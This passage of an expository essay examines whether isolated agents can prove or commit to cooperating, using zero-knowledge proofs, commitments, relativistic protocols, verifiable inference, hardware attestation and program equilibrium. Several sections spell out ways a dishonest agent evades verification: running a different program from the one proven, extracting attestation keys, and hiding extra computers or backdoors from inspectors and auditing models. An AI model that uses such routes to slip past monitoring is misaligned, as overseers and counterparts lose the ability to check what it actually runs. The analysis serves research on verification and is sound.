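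Because the decoy is false, a valid proof shows that B's claim is true. For secrecy, suppose the formula could be satisfied. A simulator could then use the satisfying assignment as its witness, just as the earlier simulator used the seed. So if no simulator exists, the formula cannot be satisfied. A short proof that no simulator exists would therefore give a short proof that the formula cannot be satisfied, and there is no such short proof.

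In fact there is no simulator. Ilango calls the proofs "effectively" zero-knowledge because ZFC has no short proof of this, and that is enough to protect B. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that a certain attack would fail if a simulator existed, and suppose the attack works anyway. A record of the attack working, combined with that proof, would give a short proof that no simulator exists. There is no such proof, so the attack must fail.

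The argument covers falsifiable security properties, where a test can determine whether an attacker has succeeded. One example is witness hiding, where seeing the proof does not help anyone find the witness. Before Ilango's work, every known one-message witness-hiding proof without trusted setup required the prover and verifier to receive extra information specific to each input length.

Ilango's Theorem 1.1 rests on three assumptions:

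- P = BPP. Random coins do not let computers efficiently solve any yes-or-no problem that they could not solve efficiently without them.
- No proof system is optimal, even if it only has to do well on infinitely many lengths. An optimal system would have proofs at most polynomially longer than those of any rival. Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that none exists, and the hard formulas come from this assumption.
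- Non-interactive witness-indistinguishable proofs exist. These are one-message proofs with perfect soundness that hide which of several possible witnesses the prover used. B needs one to hide which half of its statement it can back up.

Under these assumptions, for any falsifiable property of zero-knowledge proofs, some one-message proof with perfect soundness and no setup has that property. For any logical system, there is also such a proof that is effectively zero-knowledge to that system. In the paper's more detailed version, the second result does not need P = BPP. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable list of formulas exists for each logical system and does not give a way to find it. A separate conjecture is that the candidate list works for ZFC.

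B gives up some protection in exchange. Ordinary zero knowledge supports simulation-based guarantees, under which anything an attacker gets out of a protocol is something it could have produced without the prover. Ilango's proofs support game-based guarantees, under which an attacker will fail at a particular, testable task. They also lack deniability, as do proofs with a common reference string, and for that reason Ilango thinks a single proof system is unlikely to have every falsifiable property at once.

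In Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography*, the cryptographer Amit Sahai, who was not involved in the work, calls it the most creative and consequential paper on zero-knowledge proofs in at least a decade. The sharpest criticism comes from Krajíček, one of the two logicians behind the 1989 conjecture. Krajíček (2026), in *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*, points out that the verifier cannot prove in its own system that the formulas are unsatisfiable, because then they would not be hard for that system. The verifier has to take the soundness of the proof on trust, as does a prover that uses the same axioms, and in his words both are "handed down" the formulas. If the verifier decides to trust them and adds this as an axiom, the proof is no longer zero-knowledge relative to the enlarged system.

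The point about axioms seems to be more of a problem for the definition than for its uses, because whether an attack succeeds does not depend on which axioms the attacker believes. The point about trust is harder for isolated agents to avoid. Nobody can give A and B the same list, so they must again guess a convention, and each has to trust formulas it cannot efficiently verify. Krajíček shows that, under a different conjecture about hard formulas, the parties can have zero knowledge in the ordinary sense if they share a random string. But sharing a string brings back the setup Ilango had removed.

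Even if A and B settled on the same formulas, B would still have to send a message. Ilango calls his proofs "zero-interaction" to distinguish them from "non-interactive" proofs that rely on trusted setup, but his definition still says that "the prover sends one message to the verifier". He also notes that perfect soundness is enough to reduce any longer conversation to one message. A verifier that never accepts a false claim is still safe if it replaces all its coin flips with zeros, and B can then work out A's side of the conversation and send its own side all at once. This remaining message cannot be eliminated in the same way, because B computes it from the witness. Without it, A has only the claim and a list of formulas, both of which it could have written down without B.

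## Why a commitment binds only once someone has received it

Even if B cannot prove anything to A, it might try to bind itself to a choice with a cryptographic commitment. B cannot do this alone, because both phases of a commitment require a message to the receiver, one to fix the value and one to reveal it. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) compares the first phase to locking the value in a safe "in front of everybody".

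A commitment is hiding if the receiver learns nothing about the value before the sender opens it, and binding if the sender cannot open it to a different value. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, explain that the sender of a locked box cannot change its contents "having given away the box". An isolated agent cannot bind itself this way because it has nobody to give the box to.

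### A commitment worked by hand

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, describes a scheme that works with remainders, here after division by 23. The powers of 4 leave the remainders 4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6 and 1, and then the list repeats, so adding 11 to an exponent changes nothing. Both parties know two numbers from the list, *g* = 4 and *h* = 9. To commit to a value *s*, B draws a random *t* from 0 to 10 and computes

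*c* = *g*<sup>*s*</sup> · *h*<sup>*t*</sup> (mod 23).

In this example, 3 means "cooperate" and 4 means "defect". B commits to 3 and draws *t* = 5. When divided by 23, 4<sup>3</sup> leaves a remainder of 18 and 9<sup>5</sup> leaves 8. The product of these remainders, 144, leaves 6, so B sends A the number 6. To open the commitment, B sends 3 and 5, and A repeats the calculation to check that it gives 6.

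A learns nothing about B's value from the number 6, even with unlimited computing power. Each of the 11 possible values gives 6 for exactly one *t*: 0 with *t* = 4, 1 with *t* = 8, 2 with *t* = 1, and so on. Since B draws *t* at random, 6 is equally likely whatever the value.

One of those other openings is the value 4 with *t* = 9, because 4<sup>4</sup> leaves 3, 9<sup>9</sup> leaves 2, and 3 · 2 = 6. So B could seal "cooperate" and later open it as "defect" if it could find the 9, which is easy for someone who knows that *h* = *g*<sup>8</sup>. The commitment is then *g*<sup>3 + 8 · 5</sup> = *g*<sup>43</sup> = *g*<sup>10</sup>, and any pair for which *s* + 8*t* leaves 10 after division by 11 will open it. With *s* = 4 and *t* = 9, the sum is 76, which leaves 10.

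Binding therefore depends on B not knowing the exponent 8, the logarithm of *h* to the base *g*. Pedersen proves that anyone with two openings, (*s*, *t*) and (*s*′, *t*′), can calculate it as (*s* − *s*′)/(*t*′ − *t*). Here that is (3 − 4)/(9 − 5), or −1/4, which equals 8 modulo 11 because 4 · 8 is one less than 33. So a sender that can cheat can also find the logarithm. Anyone can find it here by trying all 11 exponents, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so for suitable numbers hundreds of digits long.

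If B had chosen *h* itself, it could have picked the exponent first and computed *h* from it. In Pedersen's scheme, either a trusted centre chooses *g* and *h* or the participants choose them by flipping coins together. For schemes of this kind, Damgård and Nielsen have the receiver generate these public numbers and send them to the committer. So A may have to send B something before B can commit.

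Damgård and Nielsen also show that two parties exchanging ordinary messages cannot make a commitment both hiding and binding against opponents with unlimited computing power. If *c* hides the value from such an A, then *c* must have an opening for every value; otherwise A could try every possible *t* and rule some values out. But an equally powerful B could find those openings too, and open *c* to a different value. If B instead uses a scheme in which *c* has only one opening, to convince A that it is bound, A can find that opening by brute force and read the value at once.

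### What changes when B hands the number over

Suppose B computes the 6 on Monday and keeps it in its memory. On Tuesday it changes its mind, deletes the 6, and commits to 4 instead, again with *t* = 5, which gives 1. If B later sends A the 1 and opens it as "defect", A's check passes, and A has no way of knowing that the 6 existed.

B has not broken the scheme. Damgård and Nielsen define breaking binding as producing one commitment with two valid openings to different values. B has produced two commitments with one opening each, which anyone may do. Unconditional binding doesn't prevent this either, since B can discard a commitment no matter how few ways there are to open it. The commitment 6 constrains B only once A has received it, because B must then open that commitment or none.

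Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments*, make receipt part of the definition. They describe an ideal commitment service, an imaginary trusted party whose behaviour a real protocol has to reproduce. The service records the sender's value and notifies the receiver that the sender has committed. Their own protocols, which they call non-interactive, still take one message to commit and another to open.

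Someone other than A can be the first recipient. B could post the 6 to a public log or send it to a timestamping service, and could not then swap it as long as the operator was honest. Canetti and Fischlin discuss a related arrangement in which servers help the two parties, and security holds if most of the servers remain secure. But the log is useful to A only if A can eventually reach it, in which case a causal channel runs from B to A through the log. If A reaches it much later, A will also want proof of the entry's date.

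A log that A can never reach might still restrain B, because B's neighbours can read it and might refuse to deal with an agent that opens a commitment as "cooperate" and then defects. If A knew enough about B's world to predict this, it would have good reason to expect cooperation. But A would be relying on a prediction about B's neighbours, just as it might rely on a prediction about B's design. The log would change B's incentives, but A would learn nothing from the entry itself.

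Predicting the 6 is no substitute for receiving it from B. To predict it from a model of B, A would normally need to know B's random *t* and the value B is committing to, and then A would have no use for the commitment. The prediction also would not bind B, because B could swap the 6 for a 1 and never have to open the 6 that A predicted.

Receiving the 6 doesn't make A more confident that B will cooperate. Because the commitment is hiding, the 6 is equally likely whether B sealed "defect" or "cooperate". The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for a transcript that A had made with the simulator. A learns the value only from the second message, which B may never send, since nothing in the scheme forces B to open the commitment.

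B may also want to know that A has the number, especially if B hopes to influence A by being committed. A could send an acknowledgement, but it could also read the message and withhold the acknowledgement. According to *Provably Secure Certified Mail* (Pfitzmann, Schunter and Waidner, 2000), there is no satisfactory protocol for fairly exchanging a message for a receipt without a third party.

If both agents commit, the one that goes second has an advantage. Liskov, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2001) point out in *Mutually Independent Commitments* that standard schemes do not guarantee that two players' values are independent. Suppose A goes first in the toy scheme and sends 6. B can send 6 back, wait for A to open it with 3 and 5, and repeat those numbers. B has then committed to the same value as A without knowing the value at the time. B could also multiply A's number by *g*, which gives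 24, and send the remainder, 1. This commits B to a value one higher than A's, so if A opens "cooperate", B can open "defect".

B can copy A's commitment only after receiving it. Copying guarantees that the two sealed values match, which an agent hoping for a deal might welcome, but the sealed value may have nothing to do with what B does.

### A sealed "cooperate" is not cooperation

Damgård and Nielsen retell a story by the cryptographer Manuel Blum about a divorcing couple, Alice and Bob, who will speak only by telephone and want to flip a coin for the car. Alice commits to a random bit and sends Bob the commitment, Bob replies with his own random bit, and Alice opens her commitment. The result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 otherwise. Neither can control the result, because Alice committed to her bit before she heard Bob's, and Bob chose his without being able to read hers.

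The protocol works well because the opened bit is a direct input to the result. But the commitment doesn't ensure that the loser hands over the car. Alice could also hang up when she sees that she has lost, unless the couple have agreed that hanging up counts as losing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A cares about B's move, which the commitment doesn't constrain. B can defect, getting 5 while A gets 0, and still open the 6 as "cooperate". Damgård and Nielsen's definitions cover which values can open a given number, not B's move in the game.

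The sealed word becomes a strategic commitment only if something acts on B, such as a contract that a court enforces, a machine that reads the opened value and makes B's move, or a deposit that B forfeits by defecting. If the forfeit is more than 2 units, B does better by cooperating whatever A does. Each of these arrangements needs someone or something to observe or control B's move, and A needs a reason to believe that the arrangement exists. A deposit in B's world gives B a motive to cooperate, but it gives A no reason to expect cooperation unless A has evidence of the deposit.

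Committing to cooperate unconditionally would be a poor offer even if the commitment were enforced, because if A knew about it, A could defect and get 5 instead of 3. B would do better with an enforced commitment to a policy, such as a program that cooperates only if A's program does. Such a policy requires information about A, so B also needs a channel from A or a very good prediction of A.

A commitment is also less useful in an acausal deal than in most games. It usually shows that the sender made a choice before learning something, such as a rival's bid. In an acausal deal, B never learns A's choice, so A knows even without a commitment that B did not wait to see it, though A still does not know what B chose.

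### Two agents on each side

One family of commitment schemes seems to get its security from isolation. Damgård and Nielsen's proof that no scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding assumes that each party sees everything the other sends. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) avoided this limit by splitting the sender into two agents who cannot communicate with each other, one to commit to the value and the other to reveal it. Adrian Kent suggested in 1999 that the speed of light could prevent them from communicating. *On the Relativistic Zero Knowledge Quantum Proofs of Knowledge* (2024) gives the condition that the agents must be further apart than light can travel during the protocol.

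In a simple version, B has two agents, B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>, at distant sites, and A places agents A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> next to them. B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> have agreed beforehand on a secret random string, say 1010.

1. A<sub>1</sub> sends B<sub>1</sub> a random string, say 0110.
2. To commit to 0, B<sub>1</sub> replies with the secret string, 1010. To commit to 1, it combines the two strings, writing a 1 wherever they differ, and replies with 1100.
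3. To open the commitment, B<sub>2</sub> tells A<sub>2</sub> the bit and the secret string. This has to happen before a signal from the first site could arrive.
4. A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> compare notes and check that the secret string and the bit explain B<sub>1</sub>'s reply.

The reply looks random to A whichever bit B chose, so the commitment is perfectly hiding. Suppose B<sub>1</sub> committed to 0 by sending 1010, and B<sub>2</sub> wants to open it as 1. B<sub>2</sub> would have to claim that the secret string was 1100, because combining that with A<sub>1</sub>'s 0110 gives 1010. But B<sub>2</sub> has not seen A<sub>1</sub>'s string and can only guess. With long strings a guess is almost certain to fail, no matter how fast B's computers are. If a single agent did the jobs of both B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>, it would have seen A<sub>1</sub>'s string and could cheat easily.

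In this scheme, B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are isolated only from each other, and only for a fraction of a second. Each is in contact with one of A's agents throughout. Across the two sites, A's agents send one string and receive two strings and the bit. A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> must also communicate with each other afterwards. Without the messages exchanged at each site, B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> would only be two isolated agents who know the same secret.

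### From 15 milliseconds to 24 hours

Lunghi, Kaniewski and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental bit commitment based on quantum communication and special relativity*, tested a quantum version with agents in Geneva and Singapore, 9,354 km apart in a straight line through the Earth. The main steps were these:

1. In Geneva, A sent B faint pulses of light in quantum states that only A knew. B measured them all in one of two ways, chosen at random, and told A which pulses it had detected. Measuring a photon one way destroys what the other measurement would have shown.
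2. B sent the results, encrypted, to its agents in both cities. A sent its agents the list of states.
3. To commit, B's two agents simultaneously gave A's agents a bit that combined B's secret bit with the choice of measurement. Since A didn't know the choice, it couldn't extract the secret.
4. About 15 milliseconds later, B's agents revealed the secret bit and the measurement results. A's agents checked that the results were the same in both cities and fitted the states that A had sent.

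To open the other bit, B would have needed the results of a measurement it had not made. A cheating B might have left some photons unmeasured and decided later, but then it would have had to get the results to both cities in time. The best place to do this is halfway between the cities. Light takes 15.6 milliseconds to reach either city from there, and this time sets the length of the commitment. The team made a hundred commitments, and with their settings a cheating B would have had at most about a one in 18 million chance of success.

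Liu, Cao and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental unconditionally secure bit commitment*, independently ran a similar protocol in China with agents more than 20 km apart. Their commitments lasted about 30 microseconds, and their limit on cheating was looser, at just under 6 per cent.

On Earth, a single round like this cannot last longer than about 21 milliseconds, because no two places are far enough apart. To make the commitment last longer, B<sub>2</sub> can commit to the secret string instead of revealing it, using a fresh question from A<sub>2</sub> and a second secret string. B<sub>1</sub> then commits to the second string in the same way, and the agents keep alternating. When B reveals the last string, A can work backwards through the others to the original bit.

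Verbanis, Martin and colleagues used this method to keep a commitment going for a full day between two sites in and around Geneva (*24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, 2016). The sites were 7 km apart, which light covers in 23.3 microseconds. Each committing agent had a one-metre optical link to its counterpart and had to answer within 3 microseconds. The probability of successful cheating was below about one in a billion, although the proofs behind that figure cover only non-quantum cheating. Earlier security proofs had required the strings to grow exponentially with the number of rounds, which limited a previous experiment to 2 milliseconds. Newer proofs showed that 128-bit strings were enough.

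The day-long commitment took five billion rounds, about 58,000 a second, and 162 gigabytes of data. This counts against treating relativistic commitment as evidence that isolated agents can bind themselves, because the longer B wanted to stay committed, the more messages its agents had to exchange with A's. If B's agents had stopped answering, A's agents would have aborted the protocol.

The security also depends on our understanding of physics being correct. *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling* (2026) considers hypothetical correlations that go beyond quantum theory. These would let the provers in one three-prover scheme open the commitment as either bit without violating relativistic causality. Nobody has observed such correlations, so this is a small worry for now.

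### Provers who cannot talk to each other

Zero-knowledge proofs can use the same kind of separation. Ben-Or and colleagues compare their two provers to suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and whom the police question in separate rooms. The provers may plan together for as long as they like before the questioning starts, but after that they cannot communicate, and neither can see what the verifier says to the other. Under these conditions, every problem in NP has a perfect zero-knowledge proof that relies on no unproven assumption about what is hard to compute. The verifier still exchanges messages with both provers.

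In practice, the verifier has to split up too. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) explains that each prover gets a verifier close by, and the verifiers use the timing of the replies to rule out communication between the provers. Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues did this in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) for the claim that three colours are enough to colour the 588 vertices of a certain graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

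Their provers first agree on two lists that give every vertex a number from 0 to 2. The two numbers for a vertex add up to its colour, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1. Each verifier names an edge and one of the lists, and its prover reads out that list's numbers for the two ends of the edge. If the verifiers name the same edge but different lists, they can add up the numbers and check that the colours differ. If they name the same list and edges that share a vertex, they can check that the provers gave the same number for that vertex. After about half a million rounds, the probability that provers limited to classical methods would pass with a false claim is at most *e*<sup>−100</sup>. The team ran the protocol at 390 metres in about two seconds and at 60 metres in about one.

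Provers might also share entangled particles, which cannot carry a message but can coordinate their answers more closely than any shared list. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, designed a protocol that is sound against such provers. One prover commits to the colours of all the vertices, and the other opens the commitments for the two vertices joined by an edge the verifier picks. With the provers 300 metres apart, all the rounds took about 0.22 seconds. Weng, Li and colleagues estimate that an earlier protocol with the same protection would have needed around 10,000 years for a graph of the same size.

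A sound proof of this kind shows that a colouring exists, but *On the Relativistic Zero Knowledge Quantum Proofs of Knowledge* notes that, with quantum cheats, this does not always imply that the provers know one. If B's claim were about what B knows, A would need a proof of knowledge.

In an acausal deal, A and B are like the two suspects, except that there are no police to question them. They may share a past, even a detailed plan, but neither can hear the other. A third party who could question both might learn a great deal by comparing their answers, but A would learn about B only if the third party reported back to A.

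## Proving what a program does, and proving that the agent runs it

A wants to know whether B's program will cooperate if A's does, and cryptographers designed verifiable computation for claims about programs. According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), a verifier can check a program's output by running the program again, relying on trusted hardware, or checking a cryptographic proof. A could run B's program again only if B handed it over, whereas a cryptographic proof can keep the program secret.

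### From a program to a short proof

B first identifies the program by sending A a hash of it, *h*, as a fingerprint. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the proof must show both that a program gives output *y* on input *x* and that this program has the published fingerprint. If B changes the program, it can no longer produce a proof that matches *h*. The system in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also hashes the model's settings and lookup tables, so even a recalibration invalidates earlier proofs.

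B then runs the program with A's program as the input and records every step. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine turns the record into equations that hold only if each instruction and each memory access followed the rules. Checking every equation would take A about as long as running the program, and would reveal the program to A. B instead convinces A that all the equations hold by answering questions at a few random points.

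The sumcheck protocol, which many proof systems for neural networks use, shows how checking a few points can be enough. Suppose one step of the program adds up 1, 2, 3 and 6, and B claims that the total is 12. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* + 2*xy* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. Both sides work with remainders after division by 101.

1. B sends the line 3 + 6*z*, which is *f*(*z*, 0) + *f*(*z*, 1). It gives 3 at *z* = 0 and 9 at *z* = 1, and A checks that these add up to 12.
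2. A picks a random number, say 5, and sends it to B. The line gives 33 there, so B now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) is 33.
3. B sends the line 11 + 11*z*, which is *f*(5, *z*). A checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 22, add up to 33.
4. A picks another random number, say 7, where the line gives 88, and checks that *f*(5, 7) is 88.

If B claimed a total of 13, it would have to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, such as 4 + 5*z*. Two different lines meet at most once, and this one meets the true line at *z* = 1. Unless A picks 1, B has to defend another false total in the next round. If A picks 5, for example, B has to defend 29 when the true value is 33. The next round gives B a second chance, so it can pass with a probability of at most 2 in 101. Real systems use a number with about 77 digits in place of 101, which makes the chance of cheating successfully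 negligible.

A saves no work when there are only four numbers, but a million numbers need only 20 rounds. The last check requires the value of *f* at a random point, which A cannot work out without B's data. B therefore commits to *f* at the start and opens the commitment only at that point. If B could choose *f* after seeing the 5 and the 7, it could pick one that fitted a false total.

For a neural network, B repeats this layer by layer. Each round of questions replaces a claim about one layer's output with a claim about the previous layer, until only the input and the committed parameters are left. A hash can supply the random numbers, which makes the proof a single message, but B still has to send it.

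Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, measured how long it takes to prove a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, running the model on 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 94.55 milliseconds. Proving that run with an earlier system took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They reduced this to 30.6 seconds by splitting the model into 12 parts, committing to the numbers that pass from each part to the next, and proving the parts in parallel. A verifier needs 0.273 seconds to check the 268.6-kilobyte proof, nearly three times as long as the model took to run, so at this size the proof protects B's secret but doesn't save A any time. For a larger model, Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that producing a proof with a system called zkLLM took 388.3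 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds.

### Stating the claim about cooperation

The simplest claim B could prove is that the program with hash *h* outputs "cooperate" when its input is A's program. To do this, B needs a copy of A's program, so messages have to travel in both directions. The two programs do not have to wait for each other, though. A could use the rule "cooperate if I receive a valid proof that program *h* outputs 'cooperate' on my program." Program *h* can determine from this rule that A will cooperate once the proof arrives.

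A more general claim would be that program *h* cooperates with every program that it can prove will cooperate with it. B can't establish this by running *h*, because there are infinitely many possible opponents. But B can write an ordinary mathematical proof, run a proof checker on it, and use verifiable computation to show that the checker accepted. A then learns the theorem and the hash, but not the program or the mathematical proof.

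*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes certificates of this general kind. They are a cryptographic version of proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets the user's safety policy. No procedure can decide such properties for every program, but B can choose a program simple enough to prove things about.

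An agent with unlimited computing power could find two programs with the same fingerprint, prove a claim about one, and run the other. Such pairs exist because there are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 bits and only 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes of 256 bits, so on average 2<sup>744</sup> strings of that length share each hash. Nobody with ordinary computers can find such a pair. To rule out this substitution for every program, A would need a fingerprint about as long as the program itself.

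### Testing an encrypted program

B could also let A test its program without reading it. Fully homomorphic encryption allows someone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the result comes out encrypted too. One protocol for cooperation uses this in three messages:

1. B encrypts its program with its own key and sends it to A.
2. A runs a test on the encrypted program. The test outputs 1 if the program looks trustworthy and 0 if it does not, and signs the answer with A's secret signing key. A can't read the encrypted answer, so it sends it to B.
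3. B decrypts the answer, checks that it is just a 0 or a 1 with a signature, and sends it back to A.

Since B cannot forge A's signature, A knows that the answer came from its own test. A record of the exchange would not convince an outsider, because A could have signed a 1 and given it to B beforehand.

However, B checks only the form of the answer, not the test that produced it, so A can replace the test with any yes-or-no question about B's program, such as whether B would give in to a threat of a certain size. Each run gives A one bit, so 20 runs would be enough to find the smallest threat that would make B give in, out of a million possible sizes. A could also hide extra bits in the signature if the signature scheme allowed several valid signatures for the same answer. In principle, A could add a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed test, but this would add to the already heavy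 computation on encrypted data.

Even if B's secrets are safe, A has tested only the program that B encrypted, and B may be running a different one. The paper on the protocol mentions this in a footnote and treats it as a separate matter.

### Three claims in one

A needs to verify three things before it can rely on B's program:

- The program with hash *h* has the right property.
- Program *h* controls B's move.
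- B has no other program that can override *h*.

A cryptographic proof establishes only that *h* has the property. B could write a cooperative program, prove everything A asks about it, and then let a different program make the move. B would then get 5 and A would get 0, even though every proof was valid. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields can use each other's tools, calls this a fundamental limit, because a zero-knowledge proof covers a fixed piece of code and does not show that the agent the verifier is dealing with runs that code.

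The program in the proof and the program B runs can differ even when B is honest. The proofs in *Show Me You Comply* are about a version of the model with rounded numbers. If B runs the original model and the decision is close, the rounded version might cooperate while the original defects.

Which program B runs is a fact about B's hardware, so A needs evidence about that hardware. B's past behaviour isn't enough to show which program it runs, even if it always matches the published program's answers when A runs that program itself. A dishonest B can also run the published program and copy its answers until the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they play only once, A has to choose before it can see B deviate.

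### Hardware that signs for its program

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep the rest of the computer from reading or altering its contents. Such a chip can produce an attestation, a report containing a hash of the program in the sealed area, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. A would normally send a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, since B could otherwise reuse an old report after changing the program.

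Attestation and cryptographic proofs can be combined because both refer to the program's hash. The proof shows that program *h* has the property, and the attestation shows that *h* is running in the sealed area, without A ever seeing *h*. Some properties, such as the absence of backdoors, are hard to state mathematically. For these, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a scheme in which a language model inside a sealed area reads the secret program and gives a verdict, which the attestation ties to the program's hash. A then depends on the language model's judgement, and the survey lists as an open question how to make such audits robust against code written to pass them while hiding a backdoor.

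A also has to trust the hardware. The manufacturer must have built the chip as promised and kept no copy of the key. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites attacks that exploit the timing of a chip's memory cache and the pattern of its memory accesses. *zk-Agreements* (2025) excludes physical tampering from its threat model. This is reasonable when the chip sits in a guarded data centre, but B owns its chip and may have centuries to take it apart. If B extracts the key, it can sign a report about any program it likes.

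A sealed program must also be B's only way to make its move. This is possible if the move is a payment and only the program holds the key that authorises it. In an acausal deal, B's move is more likely to be physical, such as using energy and raw materials for what A values. B would then have to wire the program to its machinery and disable every other control. A would need evidence of this too, because the attestation covers only the inside of the chip.

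The attestation has to travel from B's chip to A, and A's random number has to travel the other way. A might have learned the manufacturer's public key in the agents' common past, but A can't determine from this key alone which program B's chip is running now.

### Inspectors and hidden computers

A could also inspect B's hardware directly, for example by connecting probes to the processor, copying its memory and reconstructing the running program. Arms control offers a precedent. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked the output of a site in Utah. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to inspect AI hardware in which the parties disclose only information they agreed on in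 advance, and confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form.

Inspectors can find out what is running on the computers they see, but not whether B has others. A comment on the LessWrong version of the proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, points out that the scheme governs only hardware that someone has enrolled in it. Missile inspectors could ignore boxes too small to hold a missile, but a program that always outputs "defect" would fit on almost any chip.

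Logs, too, can show that B ran program *h* but not that it ran nothing else. One suggestion is to keep B's computers too busy to run a second program. If A knows that B's computers can do 100 units of work a second and that *h* needs 30, A can demand that B spend the other 70 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This works only if A knows about all of B's computers and B has no shortcut for the puzzles. With a method twice as fast, B would have 35 units to spare, more than *h* needs.

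All of these checks involve contact. A has to send inspectors or probes and hear back from them, or send puzzles and receive the answers.

### Building a successor together

The agents could build a new machine instead of inspecting each other's old hardware. They agree on a program, build a machine to run it while both watch, and hand their resources over to the machine. If the machine controls everything that B could have used to make its move, it no longer matters what other programs B has.

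A simple model of this adds a construction service to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to hand over its resources, in which case the machine makes that player's move. Suppose that A and B both submit a program that cooperates on behalf of both if both have handed over, and otherwise defects. A player that keeps control does best to defect, so the payoffs are these:

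| | B hands over | B keeps control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hands over | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A keeps control | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither player can lose by making the transfer, and both gain if they both do. The model assumes that the service is honest and that a transfer is complete. In practice, B might keep a hidden reserve, tamper with the machine during construction, or secretly build a second one. If the agents could not rule this out, they would face their original problem again during construction.

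Building a machine together also requires more contact than the other methods. Each agent has to be at the site or have a trusted instrument there that reports back. If A and B were too far apart to share a machine, they would need one in each place, and A would have to monitor the one near B. Two agents with no channel could each build the machine they thought the other would have agreed to, but A would still have to rely on a prediction of what B had built.

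### Programs that read each other's source

In open-source game theory, programs read each other's code before they choose, and they can cooperate without any of these tools. In Tennenholtz's 2004 version, which *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) summarises, players submit programs instead of choosing moves. The setup assumes that the submitted programs determine the moves, so a player cannot submit one program and act on another.

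The main example in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. They do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S.

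Let *a* be the statement that A cooperates with B, and *b* the statement that B cooperates with A. If both are FairBots, the system can reason as follows:

1. A's source code shows that if *b* is provable, then *a* is true.
2. B's source code shows that if *a* is provable, then *b* is true.
3. If "*a* and *b*" is provable, then *a* and *b* are each provable, so by the first two steps both are true.
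4. By Löb's theorem, "*a* and *b*" is provable.

Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. They exchange no messages after reading the source code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters, so the search is finite. With a limit of 10 characters, the program would find no proof and defect, but two copies cooperate if the limit is large enough.

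Seeing each other's code does not guarantee a good result. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other if they have enough room to search for proofs, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The reasoning is the same as above, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

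The first two steps of the argument about FairBots require contact, because each program must have access to the other's source code. *Robust Cooperation* quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who suggested in the 1980s that play could be "prefixed by an exchange of the players' Gödel numbers", meaning numbers that encode their programs. This exchange requires a message in each direction. Critch and colleagues define the outcome of a game by giving each agent the other's source code as input, which also requires a causal channel in each direction.

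Their notation gives each agent a copy of its own source code, and they also stipulate that the copy is accurate. Otherwise, a cheat could attach FairBot's code to a program that always defects. A real FairBot would read this code, prove that such a program would cooperate, and cooperate itself. It would get 0 and the cheat would get 5. The proof that nobody can exploit FairBot would still be valid, but it is about the program FairBot reads, not the one the cheat runs. Schlegel and Sun note that program equilibrium faces difficulties when players can't fully inspect the code, or can modify it after inspection.

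FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. *Robust Cooperation* therefore introduces PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To satisfy PrudentBot, B must reveal or prove to it how B would treat a third program.

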